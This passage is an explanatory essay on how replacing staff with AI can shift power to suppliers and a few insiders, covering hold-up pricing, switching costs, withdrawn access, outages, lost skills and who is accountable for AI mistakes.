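An employer that replaces staff with AI may depend on the supplier instead. Suppose an insurer pays ten claims reviewers $1 million a year, and a supplier offers software that does the same work for $300,000. While the insurer still employs the reviewers, the supplier can't charge more than $1 million. Once they have left, the insurer would have to spend $400,000 to recruit and train a new team, on top of its pay, so the supplier could ask for up to $1.4 million in the year the contract came up for renewal. This is hold-up, and the supplier is now in the position a skilled worker might once have had.

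If a rival supplier sells equally good software for $300,000 and switching costs $100,000, the first supplier can't charge more than $400,000. So an employer that wants to avoid dependence has to keep its switching costs low, for example by storing its prompts, records and test cases in a form that another supplier's model can use.

Competition has kept the price of AI models down so far. OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) for GPT-4 in March 2023, and $2.50 for the newer GPT-4o by August 2024. But customers of individual products have faced unexpected charges. In July 2025, the maker of the coding tool Cursor apologised for a pricing change that had caused such charges and offered refunds.

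AI suppliers can also withdraw access. In June 2025 the coding tool company Windsurf said that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before cutting off most of its direct access to Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to look for other ways to provide the models. A large customer can sometimes find another supplier quickly, as the US Defense Department did after its dispute with Anthropic. Employers have less room to negotiate over technical failures. ChatGPT stopped working for many users for much of 10 June 2025, and an employer whose staff could still do the work by hand would have lost less.

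Crowston and Bolici describe a company that relied for years on accounting software to carry out one process automatically. When the company replaced the software with a less automated system, its accountants could no longer perform the process, and the work was seriously disrupted. This is a single case and involved ordinary software, but it shows how lost skills make switching more expensive. Better AI would make an employer more dependent on its supplier, unless several suppliers offered models of similar quality or the employer ran a freely available model on its own computers.

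Power can also pass to a few people inside the organisation. *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (Willems, Hotan and colleagues, 2025) describes research on the Dutch police, who introduced an algorithm to predict crimes. Managers couldn't easily make sense of its predictions, so the force created a new job interpreting them. The people who did this job, called "knowledge brokers", came to influence how officers did their work. A model that could explain its predictions in plain language would have done much of the brokers' job and might have made them unnecessary.

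An employer whose main aim was to stop depending on anyone would pay for a second AI supplier and keep enough skilled staff to do the work if both suppliers failed. An employer that only wanted to cut costs would be more likely to accept the cheapest contract and let the staff go. Spending on these fallbacks could therefore help to show an employer's motive, although a careful firm might also pay for them simply to avoid interruptions.

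### Who answers for a mistake

One can argue that these limits are temporary because none of them makes a person necessary in principle. AI can check more work as models improve, people don't need to keep a skill that AI always supplies, employers can record more of what their staff know, and competition can restrain suppliers. On this view, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank moved too early, and a company doing the same with better models would have no reason to reverse the decision.

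Others argue that somebody qualified will always have to be accountable for serious decisions, however good the software is. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that people would always have a substantial part in automated systems, partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. California's law on health insurers, which allows only licensed professionals to refuse care, fits her prediction.

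But accountability doesn't always require a qualified person. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable for how a self-driving car drives, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the car drives itself. Lawmakers could treat medical AI the same way and make the supplier or the hospital pay for its mistakes. Patients would then have someone to sue, but there might be no one who could explain the decision or correct it in time.

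A legal duty also doesn't necessarily give the person who holds it any real authority. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, pointed out that an expert who overrules AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend the decision, so she may find it safer to agree. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone", in which a human operator takes the blame for a system she barely controls.

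How much power professionals gain from being accountable for AI's work depends on what the law requires them to do. Suppose software reads all of a hospital's scans, and one radiologist, instead of the previous 20, is responsible for the results. If the law requires her to examine the difficult scans herself, the hospital depends on her more than it did on any one of the 20. If any licensed doctor can sign for the software without looking at the scans, the hospital can replace her within a day, but her signature does little to protect patients.
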